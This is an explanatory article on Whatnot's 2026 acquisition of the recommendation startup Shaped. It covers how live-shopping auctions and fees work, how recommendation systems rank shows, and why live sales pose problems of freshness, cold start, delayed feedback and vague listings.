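# Whatnot's acquisition of the AI startup Shaped and the problem of discovery in live shopping

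## What are live shopping, Whatnot and recommendation systems?

On 15 July 2026 the live-shopping marketplace Whatnot announced that it had acquired Shaped, a New York startup that builds search and recommendation technology. According to GeekWire, Whatnot wants Shaped's team to improve how buyers find live shows, sellers and products, and did not disclose the price.

Live shopping means selling goods during a live video in which viewers can ask questions, bid and buy. PYMNTS's *Watch. Comment. Buy. AI Powers Live Shopping's Encore* (2026) compares it to television home shopping. In both, a host shows a product, talks about it and offers it for a limited time, but in live shopping the audience can respond. A viewer might type a question about a stain on a sleeve, see the seller turn the sleeve to the camera, and buy with a tap without leaving the video. The format grew quickly in China after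 the e-commerce company Alibaba launched Taobao Live in 2016, according to the company profile *Whatnot* (Gagne and Maini, 2024), and it remains far bigger there than in the United States.

### One purchase, start to finish

Suppose a buyer wants a secondhand denim jacket. Before she can bid on Whatnot, she must save a payment method and a shipping address. The app then gives her a home feed of shows, which are live video sessions, each run by one seller. She can scroll the feed, search, or follow a notification to a seller she already likes. The industry calls all of these routes to a show, seller or product "discovery". She taps a show where a seller is going through a rail of old jackets.

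The seller holds one up, sets a starting price and starts a clock. Whatnot tells buyers that many auctions end in 30 seconds or less. She can swipe to place the next valid bid, or she can type in the most she would pay and let the app raise her bid in steps up to that limit. If she enters $60 and her bid stands at $50 when the timer reaches zero, she pays $50 plus shipping and tax, which Whatnot automatically charges to her saved payment method. Under the standard timer, each new bid adds a few seconds so that rivals can respond. Sellers can also choose a "sudden death" auction, in which the clock gets no extra time. Bids are binding. She has 24 hours to ask the seller to cancel, but the seller can refuse.

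Auctions are the most common format, but a show may also include fixed-price items, discounts that last a few seconds and giveaways. Card sellers run "breaks", in which buyers pay for spots in an unopened box and the seller opens it on camera and shares out the cards. Buyers do not always have to be watching. If the seller listed the jacket before going live, the buyer could have left a "pre-bid", a maximum that the app uses to bid for her once the auction begins. Many sellers also keep a shop of fixed-price goods open between shows.

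Whatnot's guide to seller fees gives an almost identical example. The item sells for $50, and the buyer pays $58.70 with shipping and tax. Whatnot takes an 8% commission on the sale price, which is $4.00, and a payment processing fee of 2.9% of the $58.70 plus 30 cents, which comes to $2.00. The seller keeps $44.00, which has to cover the cost of the jacket, and usually receives the money once the carrier confirms delivery.

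Bigger sellers now pay lower fees. *Whatnot Cuts Fees For High-Volume Sellers, Takes Aim At eBay Live* (Morton, 2026) reported the change in September, and size.ly's *Whatnot Fee Calculator* lists the rates in force since September 21. A US seller with under $15,000 of sales in four weeks still pays 8% in most categories (4% for coins), so the $44 in the example still applies to a small seller. A fashion seller with $500,000 or more pays 4.5%. Whatnot charges nothing to list an item and adds no platform fee for the buyer.

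Since May 2023, Whatnot has let sellers buy the first position in their category's feed for 15 minutes, which Gagne and Maini describe as its first advertising product. A show may therefore appear at the top of a feed because the seller paid for it. Apart from advertising, Whatnot's income depends on purchases rather than viewing, so an hour of entertaining video in which nobody buys anything earns it no commission.

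### From Funko Pops to fresh fish

Grant LaFontaine and Logan Head founded Whatnot in December 2019. LaFontaine had sold Pokémon cards as a schoolboy, and Head had been a senior product manager at the sneaker marketplace GOAT. Their first version had no live video, and LaFontaine later described it as something like a high-end Craigslist. The founders soon narrowed it to collectibles, first sneakers and then Funko Pops, which are vinyl figures of film characters, athletes and the like. Head then spent about six weeks writing the live-video feature.

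They tried it out one evening in July 2020, in a rented house. LaFontaine hosted and sold $5,000 of Funko Pops in a few hours. He said in *Whatnot is worth $11.5 billion—and its sellers just hit one billion orders* (Garfinkle, 2026) that he could not have sold that many on eBay in a year. *How Whatnot's founders turned 100 investor rejections...* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), apparently a reprint from Fortune, adds that the pair had listed half of their figures at fixed prices and kept the other half for the video, because they did not know which would work better. The result was promising but limited as evidence, since it came from one host selling one kind of product while the pandemic kept customers at home.

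Whatnot's founders talked to more than 100 investors before raising their first $300,000, partly because few of them understood why anyone would collect the items it sold. Collectors were already interested, and Whatnot added what they asked for, such as sports cards, comic books and action figures. In 2021 it still had only five categories, all collectibles and all in the United States, the investor Laela Sturdy recalled in *In AI-obsessed Silicon Valley, live commerce platform Whatnot...* (Garfinkle, 2026).

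By early 2024 the range had widened to fashion, electronics, jewelry and food. One San Diego seller now streams his fishing trips and sends viewers the catch. LaFontaine guessed in April 2023 that fashion might become the largest category within a year or two. It may have taken a little longer, but by July 2026 fashion had the most orders, according to Morton in *Whatnot Acquires Shaped As AI Push Expands Across Live Selling*. However, cllct's *Whatnot doubled sales to more than $8 billion in 2025* lists sports cards and trading-card games as the two best-selling categories in the United States that year. The two rankings cover different periods and may also measure different things, since a category can lead in orders without leading in dollars.

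Whatnot has been adding categories faster. Retail Brew (2025) counted nine countries and more than 140 categories in November. According to Morton, Whatnot added more than 35 categories during 2025 and about 45 more in the first half of 2026. AlleyWatch's *Whatnot Acquires Shaped to Bolster AI-Powered Discovery Across Its Live Commerce Platform* (2026) puts the 45 in the first half of 2025 instead. That year looks like a mistake, because Whatnot would hardly describe its 2025 total as "more than 35" if it had added 45 by June.

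### How big Whatnot is

Live sales on Whatnot came to more than $8 billion in 2025, over twice the 2024 total. This figure is the value of all goods sold, and most of the money goes to sellers, so it is not comparable to an ordinary retailer's sales, which are the retailer's own revenue. An 8% commission on $8 billion would be $640 million, and lower rates in some categories would bring the actual commission below that.

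In June 2026 Whatnot told Garfinkle that its sellers had passed one billion orders. LaFontaine added that the vast majority had come in the previous six months, and that sellers now averaged a couple of million orders a day. Even at two million a day, six months of orders would come to about 365 million, a little over a third of the total. Orders are clearly growing fast, but "vast majority" is probably an exaggeration.

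Fortune's figure of "more than 20 million new accounts" in a year also needs care, because some people register to watch, enter a giveaway or look around, and never buy anything. Whatnot reports first-time buyers separately, but only as a growth rate of 285% in a year. Without a starting figure, the public record does not show how many buyers Whatnot has.

Whatnot raised $225 million in October 2025 at a valuation of $11.5 billion. On 7 August 2026, Garfinkle reported in Fortune, in an exclusive from Whatnot, that the company had raised another $545 million at a valuation of $20 billion. The investment firms Iconiq, Lightspeed and Avra led that round. The report appeared three weeks after the Shaped announcement, so articles about the acquisition still value Whatnot at a little over $11 billion.

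### How a recommendation system picks ten shows

When the buyer opens the app, thousands of streams are running at once, according to PYMNTS. Shaped says Whatnot carries more than 500,000 hours of live video a week. Dividing that by the 168 hours in a week gives an average of about 3,000 shows at any moment, which is consistent with the PYMNTS figure, and there are presumably many more on a weekday evening. She will look at perhaps ten before she picks one or closes the app.

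A recommendation system is software that predicts what each user will want and chooses what to display. It usually works in two stages, retrieval and ranking. The example that follows uses the standard steps with invented numbers.

Retrieval cuts the 3,000 shows down to a list of, say, 300 candidates. It has to be quick, so it relies on fairly crude signals, such as sellers she follows, categories she has bought from, and shows that are drawing people with similar purchases. These signals can miss a show she would have liked, and a show that retrieval drops cannot reach her feed.

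The ranking stage then evaluates the remaining 300 shows in more detail. For each show, a model trained on the past behavior of many users estimates how likely this buyer is to take actions such as staying for a minute or making a purchase. The pieces of information given to the model are called features. They can describe the buyer, such as the number of bids she placed in the last hour or the price of the last jacket she bought; the show, such as the number of people now watching; or the two together, such as how often she has bought from this seller.

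The system still has to use those estimates to rank the shows. Suppose the model estimates a 30% chance that she stays for a minute at the denim show and a 4% chance that she buys something. For a noisy sneaker show, the chances are 50% and 1%. If the company decides that a purchase is worth 20 times as much as a minute's stay, the denim show scores 0.30 + (20 × 0.04) = 1.10 and the sneaker show scores 0.50 + (20 × 0.01) = 0.70, so the denim show goes first. If a purchase is worth only five times as much, the scores become 0.50 and 0.55, and the sneaker show goes first. The order changes even though the predictions are the same, because it also depends on the value given to a purchase, which people at the company have to choose based on what they think the feed is for.

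The ten shows with the highest scores fill the feed, perhaps after a final adjustment so that she doesn't get ten denim shows in a row. The ranking relies on information that goes out of date quickly during a live sale. If the last good jacket has just sold, the denim show may no longer belong in first place. Shortly after the Shaped announcement, Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* reported that Whatnot had cut the time its recommendations take to reflect changes, such as a product selling out, to minutes.

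All of this depends on the buyer's history. Someone who created an account this morning has no purchases, bids or followed sellers, so the system has little to base recommendations on. Engineers call this the cold start problem, and it also applies to recommending new sellers and items. A system can show new users whatever is popular or ask them what they like. New sellers aren't popular yet, so the system may have to display some unproven shows to learn how well they do. This is called exploration, and it can reduce sales because an unproven show may take a slot from one that would have sold more.

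To test whether a change improves the system, companies run an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares the results. Suppose 100,000 people get the old feed and 100,000 get a new one, and 2,000 of the first group buy something, compared with 2,100 of the second. The conversion rate, here the share of people who buy, is 2.0% for the old feed and 2.1% for the new one, a relative increase of 5%. If the two feeds were equally good, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine, so a careful team would keep the test running before trusting the result. Random assignment matters as much as the size of the groups. If the company had switched everyone to the new feed in December and compared sales with November, it couldn't have separated the effect of the feed from that of Christmas shopping.

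## What did Whatnot buy when it acquired Shaped?

Whatnot already had its own engineers working on recommendations when it bought Shaped. The deal added a team that had spent five years building recommendation systems for other companies, along with the software that team had written. According to AlleyWatch, nearly a dozen engineers and researchers were to join Whatnot, where Shaped's chief executive, Tullie Murrell, would lead a new applied AI research group. The companies kept the price private, so outsiders cannot tell how Whatnot valued the software against the staff.

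### Shaped before the sale

Murrell founded Shaped in 2021 with Daniel Camilleri and Shai Bruhis. Murrell had led machine-learning teams at Meta, including one that worked on ranking Instagram Reels and video ads, according to *Shaped*, the company's Product Hunt launch page, where it answered questions from the public. Most online shops, unlike large technology companies, could not afford such teams, so Shaped rented them a ready-made system.

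Shaped was a small company. It announced a $1.9 million funding round in April 2022, and TechCrunch's *Shaped raises $8M Series A* (2024) covered another $8 million in July 2024. The total is close to the $10 million that AlleyWatch gives. Whatnot raised more than 20 times that amount in its October 2025 round alone. Shaped's investors included Madrona, a Seattle venture firm, and Y Combinator, which funds very young startups.

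Shaped had some well-known customers. Modern Retail names the television shopping company QVC and the publisher Vox Media, which used Shaped to personalize a news feed for New York Magazine. In June 2026, Shaped's home page also displayed the logos of the camper van rental marketplace Outdoorsy, the Australian retailer Kogan and the prediction market Polymarket. The company said it had "hundreds of marketplaces and content companies" as customers, but outsiders can't check that figure.

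On Product Hunt, Shaped reported that the grocery app Trela had raised its average order value by 16%, that the fashion rental marketplace Brandazine had multiplied its conversion rate by 2.2, and that the beauty app Supergreat had increased watch time by 131%. Shaped chose these examples itself and did not give group sizes or describe the feeds it had replaced. Those feeds matter because a company that shows everyone the same list can gain a lot from its first personalized feed. Whatnot had already been personalizing its feed for years, so it should expect smaller gains.

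### From a catalogue to a ranked list

A secondhand-clothing shop that signed up for Shaped would start by connecting its databases, and Shaped would copy the data into tables. One table would hold the catalogue, with a row for each jacket or shirt. Another would record user actions, such as who clicked on or bought which item, and when. According to Shaped's *Real-time vs batch connectors*, user actions can stream in within 30 seconds, while data from most ordinary databases arrives in batches every 15 minutes.

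The shop then cleans and combines the tables, and it can use AI to fill in missing data. Shaped's *The basics* gives the example of adding a garment's color from its photograph, which would help with secondhand listings that don't mention the color.

Next, Shaped trains models on the shop's data. These range from a simple popularity count to models that learn from the order of each user's past actions. The software also turns descriptions and pictures into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar items. A search for "jean jacket" can then find an item listed as "denim coat".

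According to Shaped's older documentation, the company chose among models by testing them on data held back from training, then running A/B tests on real users. Murrell explained on Product Hunt that a new version typically runs in "shadow" for about 30 minutes, handling real requests without showing anyone its results. It then serves a small share of users for another 30 minutes, and replaces the old version only if the click rate and the system's technical measurements look good.

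All of this happens before the buyer opens the app. When she does, the shop sends Shaped a request, and the software carries out four steps: retrieve, filter, score and reorder.

Retrieval works much as it did in the earlier example of 3,000 live shows, and Shaped says it usually leaves about a thousand candidates. Filtering then removes anything that breaks a fixed rule, such as a jacket that has already sold or one that the seller won't ship to her country. Shaped's *Key concepts* calls these rules "business rules", and they involve no prediction.

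Scoring does involve prediction. In Shaped's *The Anatomy of Modern Ranking Architectures*, the company recommends splitting the chance of a purchase into two parts:

P(purchase) = P(click) × P(purchase | click)

The last term is the chance that she buys the item once she has clicked on it. Shaped trains a separate model for each part, the click model on everything users saw and the purchase model only on the items they clicked. For a shop, Shaped suggests multiplying the result by the item's price.

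Suppose a shopper has a 10% chance of clicking on a $60 jacket and a 5% chance of buying it if she clicks. The chance of a purchase is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, and multiplying by the price gives a score of $0.30. A $15 T-shirt has a 20% chance of a click and an 8% chance of a purchase after a click, so the chance of a purchase is 1.6% and the score is $0.24. The jacket ranks first because the score includes price, even though she is about three times as likely to buy the T-shirt.

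The model scores each item independently of the other candidates, so nearly identical jackets could fill the top of the list. Reordering spreads them out and can also make room for exploration.

Customers write these steps in ShapedQL, Shaped's version of the standard database query language, SQL. A Shaped employee said on Product Hunt that one customer had replaced 3,000 lines of search rules with 30 lines of ShapedQL. This convenience was a large part of what Shaped sold. The four steps are common in the industry, and a company with enough engineers can build them without Shaped.

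### What "under 50 milliseconds" measures

Shaped advertised a response time of under 50 milliseconds, measured from when the software receives a request to when it returns a ranked list. Shaped's *Sub-100ms Discovery* breaks down an example search for a red floral dress under $100. Retrieval takes 12 milliseconds, filtering 6, scoring 14 and reordering 8, for a total of 40. Shaped says people experience anything under 100 milliseconds as instant, so a shopper would be unlikely to notice a further improvement.

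In this setup, the response is fast partly because Shaped has already calculated the models' predictions and stored them in memory. The 14 milliseconds is the time needed to look them up. Shaped estimates that running a personalization model at the moment of the request would typically add 80 to 150 milliseconds. The response may therefore use a prediction made before the shopper's latest click.

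Requests can also take longer than 50 milliseconds. Elsewhere, Shaped gives a range of 40 to 100 milliseconds for all four steps under moderate load. Asked on Product Hunt about the slowest 1% of requests, Murrell gave no figure for them but said the company typically aims for a median of 30 milliseconds, which means that half of all requests take longer than that.

A quick response can also be wrong because the information behind it is old. Shaped's *Why Your AI Agent Is Always Wrong* gives the example of a shop that updates its records at 2 a.m. and sells out of an item at 9 a.m. A customer who asks at 3 p.m. hears that the item is still in stock.

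Engineers call the age of the information "freshness". The delay of minutes in Whatnot's recommendations measures freshness, while Shaped's 50 milliseconds is a response time, so the two figures don't show how much faster Shaped was. A better comparison is with the 30 seconds that Shaped needs to take in a new event, which is as long as many Whatnot auctions last. That figure covers only the arrival of the data, and the stored predictions may take longer to update.

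### What the companies wanted

Morton reports that Whatnot's work will initially focus on matching buyers with relevant shows, sellers and products as stock and activity change. Murrell added a longer-term goal of balancing what a buyer wants now against the health of the marketplace. A feed that always favored the show most likely to make a sale in the next minute could leave new sellers without viewers, and some would give up.

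Two days after the announcement, PYMNTS argued that poor discovery explains why live shopping is huge in China and still small in the United States, and presented the purchase as an attempt to fix that. Neither Murrell nor Emmanuel Fuentes, Whatnot's vice president of data and AI, made this claim in their statements about the deal. Whatnot's chief product officer, Tom Verrilli, even told Modern Retail that discovery had "historically set Whatnot apart". A company can want better recommendations simply because its current ones make money, regardless of why live shopping is still small in the United States.

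The companies offered one number as a sign of how much there was to gain. Cross-category buying on Whatnot, in which someone who came for sports cards also buys, say, a jacket, had risen 170% in a year. The increase is hard to interpret because Whatnot's total sales more than doubled in 2025 and it was adding dozens of categories. Cross-category buying would probably have risen a good deal even if the recommendations hadn't changed.

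### People or software?

Technology companies sometimes buy a startup mainly to hire its staff, which is called an "acqui-hire". The public statements about Shaped give evidence both for and against this description. Fuentes said that Whatnot would "incorporate their tech", and Murrell spoke of integrating Shaped's product into Whatnot. Benzinga's *Whatnot Bets on AI Discovery With Acquisition of Shaped* (2026) also reported that Whatnot would combine Shaped's technology with its existing systems. But Shaped's own announcement is mostly about the team. It describes engineers and researchers joining Whatnot to work on a problem that Murrell called "genuinely open research territory".

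That phrase suggests that the software was not the main thing Whatnot wanted. Murrell wrote that live marketplaces kept coming up as a problem that standard methods didn't solve, and that adjusting an ordinary retrieval and ranking system would not be enough. If he is right, Shaped's existing product would not have been enough either, and Whatnot needed people who could build something new. Murrell's team had already seen where the usual approach fell short.

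Price is another reason for doubt, because Whatnot could have rented the software. Shaped's published rate was $42 per million requests, so a billion requests a month would have cost Whatnot $42,000 a month, or $504,000 a year, before charges for training and storage. Shaped puts the cost of one machine-learning engineer at $165,000, so the requests would have cost about as much as three engineers, while Whatnot took on nearly a dozen people.

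The software's measured advantage over its competitors was also modest in places. On its home page, Shaped compared its software with Amazon Personalize and Recombee on how often the top ten results included an item the user chose. Shaped scored 49.5%, and the closer competitor scored 45.7%. The benchmark was Shaped's own and presumably a favorable one.

The purchase looks mainly like a hiring deal, with some useful software included. Whatnot may have wanted to buy the software rather than rent it to avoid depending on a supplier that also worked for its competitors, and only an owner could freely rebuild the code for live auctions. Shaped's tools for streaming data and testing new models could also save Whatnot's engineers time, even if the ranking models were of little use. If Whatnot's engineers reported that Shaped's code was running in the live feed, that would be a good reason to reconsider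 whether the deal was mainly about hiring.

### What happened to Shaped's service

Shaped's customers were more immediately concerned with whether they could keep using it. "Nothing changes today," the company wrote on 15 July. It promised to contact every customer directly with details and to support them "through the transition", but did not say what they would be moving to or when.

As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced whether the service will continue. Customers may know more, since Shaped planned to tell them individually. The word "transition" suggests that they will eventually have to leave. So does the transfer of the team, because a service like this needs engineers to run it. But this is an inference, and Whatnot could have kept a few people on it or agreed to honor existing contracts.

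Other startups have been clearer about when they would shut down. Agency (2026), an AI startup whose team was joining the marketing-software company Klaviyo, announced its sale on 5 August and said it would shut down on 31 August, which gave customers less than four weeks to find a replacement.

A customer leaving Shaped would still have its original data, because Shaped worked from copies. It would need to replace the models, the cleaned-up tables and the ranking instructions. The short ShapedQL programs that made the service attractive would become a drawback, since they can't simply run on another supplier's system. Shaped estimated in its marketing that building a comparable system from separate tools would take three to six weeks. The change would probably be hardest for companies without machine-learning staff, the ones Shaped most wanted to help.

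### What the sale means for QVC

Shaped's *Increasing 'For You' feed watch time* identifies the customer as Sune, a separate video-shopping app that QVC's parent company created for younger buyers. The documented connection between Shaped and QVC is therefore narrower than the press coverage suggests. If QVC still used Shaped, it would have a further reason to worry, because its supplier now belongs to a competitor in live video.

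QVC Group's *Introducing sune, a Next-Generation Experiential Shopping Platform* (2023) announced the app's test version that April. Sune was a marketplace for other companies' goods, with more than 400 brands according to Retail TouchPoints, whereas QVC itself mostly owns what it sells. Sune had been ordering its videos by fixed rules, such as newest first, and had no machine-learning team. Shaped says its personalized feed increased watch time by "double digits", which could mean anything from 10% to 99%. Shaped published no sales figure, though longer viewing may also have led to more purchases.

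It is unclear whether Sune still operates, or whether QVC used Shaped anywhere else. QVC's logo was not among the customer logos on Shaped's home page in June 2026. This is weak evidence that QVC was no longer a customer, because a startup would normally display such a well-known customer, but companies choose which logos to show.

If QVC was still a customer, it would want to know how long the service will last and what happens to its data. Shaped's software collects records of what people watch, click on and buy, which would interest any competitor. Murrell said on Product Hunt that each customer's fast-access data had its own separate store, but what a new owner may do with customers' data depends on contracts that the companies have not published. There is no public evidence that Whatnot has used any Shaped customer's data.

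QVC does have other ways to reach shoppers online. In June it held a live event with TikTok Shop for its 40th anniversary (Walk-Morris, 2026, *QVC celebrates 40th anniversary with TikTok Shop event*). TikTok's recommendation system can bring viewers to QVC there. QVC has also used a shopping assistant from alby on its product pages, and alby reported a 1.5% increase in conversion. The assistant answers shoppers' questions, so it could not replace a system that ranks videos. Alby has since been bought too, by Insider One.

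QVC Group also had much bigger problems than losing a software supplier and having to replace the feed in an app like Sune. On the day Whatnot announced the Shaped deal, QVC Group (2026) announced that a court had approved its plan to restructure its debts. It left bankruptcy in August owing over $5 billion less, with access to a new $600 million credit line (PYMNTS, *QVC Group Emerges From Bankruptcy With $600 Million Asset-Backed Facility*, 2026). Its chief executive stepped down at the same time, and Mike George, a former head of the company, took over temporarily (Moore, *QVC Group exits Chapter 11, CEO steps down*, 2026). Whatnot's growing audience is probably a greater threat to QVC than its ownership of Shaped.

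## Why is a live sale harder to recommend than an ordinary product?

An ordinary online shop can sell the same new denim jacket from the same page for months. Each visit adds to the record of who clicks and who buys, and the shop can safely update its recommendations overnight. A live sale changes while people are watching it. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty for shopping ads on Kuaishou, a large Chinese platform for short videos and live streams. Each ad leads to a live stream where the host's way of selling and the products, prices and stock can change within minutes, even though the stream keeps the same ID.

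### Stock that changes by the second

Verrilli told Modern Retail that inventory on Whatnot "changes second by second". He also warned against recommending a show because of what the seller sold yesterday. If a seller sold denim on Monday and sells sneakers on Tuesday, recommendations based on Monday's sales would send denim buyers to the wrong show.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how fresh the information needs to be. Assume that items stay on sale for 10 minutes on average and that the times follow an exponential distribution. This means that an item has the same chance of selling in the next minute however long it has already been there. If the system last checked the stock d minutes ago, the chance that an item it found then is still available is

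P(still available) = e^(−d/10)

The 10 can be replaced with a different average. The table also includes averages of 30 seconds, which is closer to a single auction, and 30 days, which is closer to an ordinary shop.

| Age of the information | Average 30 seconds | Average 10 minutes | Average 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 5 minutes | under 0.01% | 61% | over 99.9% |
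| 1 hour | practically 0 | 0.25% | 99.9% |
| 24 hours | practically 0 | practically 0 | 97% |

A nightly update works well for an ordinary shop but is useless for the 10-minute items. Even after an hour, only one in 400 of those items is still available. Cutting the delay from an hour to five minutes raises the chance that an item is still available to 60.65%, and cutting it from five minutes to one still helps a good deal. With information that is five minutes old, responding 100 milliseconds faster raises that chance only to 60.66%.

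The averages are invented, and the exponential assumption is a simplification. Real auctions are timed, so an item that has been up for 25 seconds is much closer to selling than one that has just appeared. The calculation also ignores sellers who have a second, identical jacket. But no plausible change to these assumptions would make 100 milliseconds matter when the information is minutes old.

Whatnot's delay is now several minutes, and the 30-second column shows that nearly every item up for auction is gone by then. Updates at that speed can stop the app from recommending a show that has run out of denim, but they can't bring a buyer to a particular jacket once its auction has started. To do that, the system needs information about the jacket before the auction starts.

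### Shows with no fixed end

Verrilli compared recommending live shows with recommending films. Someone who opens a film service at 7:30 on a Friday evening probably has about an hour free, and the service has every film's running time. The end of a Whatnot show is harder to predict because the seller can stop when the stock runs out or continue if the bids are good. The length of each auction is also uncertain, because new bids extend it. If the app sends a buyer to a show three minutes before it ends, she will probably leave with nothing, when the app could have recommended another show.

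In *KuaiLive-M3*, Guo, Ou and colleagues (2026) published the viewing records of about 22,000 Kuaishou users over four weeks in March 2026. Of the streams they watched, 80.6% lasted no more than four hours, but some ran for more than eight and a few for more than 24. The longest were typically news channels and other continuous streams, so live sales probably vary less in length.

The audience also tended to peak early in a broadcast and then shrink. If Whatnot's shows follow the same pattern, a slow system will miss the time when a seller could most easily build an audience, although a buyer who arrives late may face fewer rival bidders.

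### New shows without a record

Every show starts with no viewers, bids or sales of its own. At a seller summit in April 2026, Whatnot said that sellers who went live five times a week, for 30 hours or more in their first month, reached revenue milestones faster. At 30 hours, each show would average about 90 minutes. If the system takes an hour to detect that such a show is selling well, it has half an hour left to send buyers there. Chalk, which supplies part of Whatnot's computing system, reports that Whatnot has cut its cold start delay from about 24 hours to less than one hour. With the old delay, most shows would have ended before the system had picked up any information about them.

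A seller's earlier shows can supply some of the missing sales history, unless the seller is new or has switched categories, such as from cards to clothes. Whatnot's many new categories also start without a sales history.

Guo and colleagues' data show how thinly viewers spread themselves across live streams. In four weeks, 22,000 users watched about 6.6 million different streams. Of those streams, 60.4% had only one viewer in the sample, and only 0.1% had more than 100. *LiveForesighter* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) puts Kuaishou's daily users at 400 million, so the sample amounts to about one in 18,000 of them. A stream with one viewer in the sample may therefore have had hundreds or thousands in all.

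### Purchases that come long after the click

A recommendation system learns from results, and a purchase comes later than a click. On Kuaishou, according to Lu and colleagues, people generally watch for more than 10 minutes before they buy. If a buyer opens the denim show at 8:00 and wins a jacket at 8:14, a system that collects its results at 8:10 will record her visit as a failure and may recommend less denim to her in future. Waiting until the next morning would capture the purchase, but thousands of shows will have ended by then.

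The streaming service Twitch faces the same choice over a longer period. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (Gu, Mendoza-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) explains that counting a missing response as a "no" too early puts errors into the training data, while waiting makes the data old. A Twitch viewer might watch a channel several times over a few weeks before following it, and buy a subscription even later. Twitch therefore waits 14 days for some results. Online advertisers face similar delays. *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a purchase can follow the first click by hours or even weeks.

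Whatnot's delays should usually be shorter, because buyers must decide before an auction ends. But a new buyer may watch a seller three or four times before their first bid. The longer-term goal Murrell described, keeping the whole marketplace healthy, would take weeks or months to measure.

Faster data feeds don't solve this problem, because a model also has to wait for the outcomes it learns from. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts how long a user will spend watching a particular streamer over the next three days. When the model goes into service on Friday, it has complete results only up to Monday. It may receive a viewer's latest clicks on Friday, but it interprets them using patterns from Monday or earlier.

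To see whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on data up to a certain day and then left it unchanged for four days, and its predictions got worse. The experiment measured watch time, so it doesn't show how quickly predictions of purchases would go out of date.

Purchases are also rare. In a week of Twitch data, Gu and colleagues found that viewers clicked on channels nearly 90 times as often as they followed them, and paid even less often than they followed. People open Whatnot to shop, so its ratio of purchases to clicks is presumably better, but a new show will still get many clicks before it has enough sales for the system to learn from. Until then, the system has to rely on clicks, even though a noisy sneaker show can attract many and sell very little.

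### Interest that depends on the host

Lu and colleagues describe a typical sale on Kuaishou. The host spends a long time introducing a product and chatting with the audience, then counts down and releases it, often at a discount. New viewers arrive at a fairly steady rate during the introduction, and the number jumps when the product is released. Lu and colleagues treat such jumps as a sign that viewers are having a better experience, although the discount alone could explain them.

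The best time to send a buyer to a live sale is hard to choose. One who arrives at the countdown may have no time to ask how a jacket fits, and one who arrives five minutes earlier may get bored and leave. A buyer's interest can also change during a stream. Ye and colleagues point out that a person may start out watching casually, become curious about a product and then decide to buy it.

The system also has to consider what the host will do next. Cao, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Foresight Prediction Enhanced Live-Streaming Recommendation*, note that a viewer's engagement depends on whether future content suits her, but a model has no access to that content. In the freshness example, if items last 10 minutes on average and she watches for 10 minutes before she is ready to buy, only 37% of the items that were on sale when she arrived will still be there, and much of what she can buy will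 have appeared since.

Some hosts are fairly predictable. Lu and colleagues found that one seller of women's clothing tended to sell jackets, coats and sweaters close together, while a seller of beauty products grouped foundation with concealer and setting powder. A system can use patterns like these to guess what a host will sell next. Whatnot's sellers may be harder to predict, because they can change their plans to suit the audience. If a viewer asks for Levi's in medium, the seller might spend the next 10 minutes looking through a box of jeans.

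### Listings that don't describe the item

Many Whatnot sellers never tell the app what they are selling. Whatnot's guide for new sellers gives the example of someone with 100 items to auction, each weighing one to two kilograms. The guide recommends a single listing titled "1–2 kilos" with a quantity of 100. The app then labels the items "1–2 kilos #1", "1–2 kilos #2" and so on, and the seller tracks them with sticky notes.

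Suppose item 37 is a medium denim jacket. A buyer who searches for "medium denim jacket" can't find it by its title. If she comes across the show anyway and wins the jacket, her purchase history records its price, category and weight, but not its brand, color or size. The next time she opens the app, the system has little evidence that she likes denim.

Such generic listings are normal on Whatnot. Morton, citing the Whatnot post *Built for Live: Listings*, reports that most listings in 2025 relied on descriptions such as "item as shown", "random pull" or "listen for size". Whatnot estimates that generic listings saved sellers eight million hours that year. If a full description takes a minute to write, a seller with 100 jackets that might sell for $10 each would spend 100 minutes describing them and, at 30 seconds each, only 50 minutes auctioning them.

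Software can recover some of the missing details from the video. The data from Guo and colleagues, for instance, include numerical summaries of short clips that a model produced from the pictures and a transcript of the speech. But software can't describe the jacket from the video until the host holds it up, and somebody may have bought it half a minute later. A listing written before the show gives buyers time to find the jacket in a search and leave a pre-bid.

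### Do better listings cause more sales?

According to Morton, Whatnot found that 91% of new buyers made their first purchase through a non-generic listing, although detailed listings were only a small share of its inventory. Whatnot said at the seller summit that this was because new buyers don't trust "random pulls". That is plausible, since new buyers have no reason yet to trust the seller either.

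But the 91% leaves out people who looked and didn't buy. Imagine that new users open 91,000 detailed listings and 9,000 generic ones, and that 1% of views of either kind lead to a first purchase. Detailed listings would then account for 910 of the 1,000 purchases, or 91%, without being any better at persuading people to buy. Newcomers may well see a similarly lopsided mix, because Whatnot keeps detailed listings up after a show ends, while temporary ones disappear.

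A shop that writes full descriptions may also have better photographs, well-known brands and fixed prices, any of which could win over a new buyer.

Whatnot's other figure is that fashion converts at about one-third the rate of sports cards and memorabilia. Poor listings could be part of the reason, because a buyer needs to know a jacket's size before bidding on it. But the two categories differ in many other ways. Card collectors don't have to worry about fit, only about getting the right card in good condition, and they often arrive knowing exactly what they want. People may watch a fashion show just to see the clothes. Fashion also gets the most orders, so if both figures count orders the same way, it must attract more than three times as many views as sports cards, and probably many more casual viewers.

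Whatnot's figure for pre-bids has a similar weakness. Orders with a pre-bid are worth about 45% more on average, but people may bid in advance mainly on expensive items.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Whatnot could randomly choose which jackets in a seller's next few shows get a full listing, leave the rest as "item as shown", and compare how many sold in each group and at what price. Showing the details to only half of the buyers would work less well, because the two halves would be bidding against each other in the same auctions. Whatnot does not appear to have published such a test.

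### Templates, variants and Shopify

Whatnot is trying to get better descriptions without making sellers type much more, partly by importing them from Shopify. Since 29 April 2026, merchants have been able to connect their Shopify shops to Whatnot. Before that, they had to copy their catalogues or track stock by hand, according to Modern Retail's *Live-shopping platform Whatnot taps Shopify to reach millions of merchants* (2026).

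The connection copies titles, descriptions, prices, product options and stock levels from Shopify, and Whatnot says it updates them in near real time. This helps keep product data current as well as fill in what's missing. Each product must have a title, picture, price, quantity, weight and shipping profile, and some categories need more details for live sales. The products arrive as fixed-price listings, so a seller who wants to auction them has to change the format.

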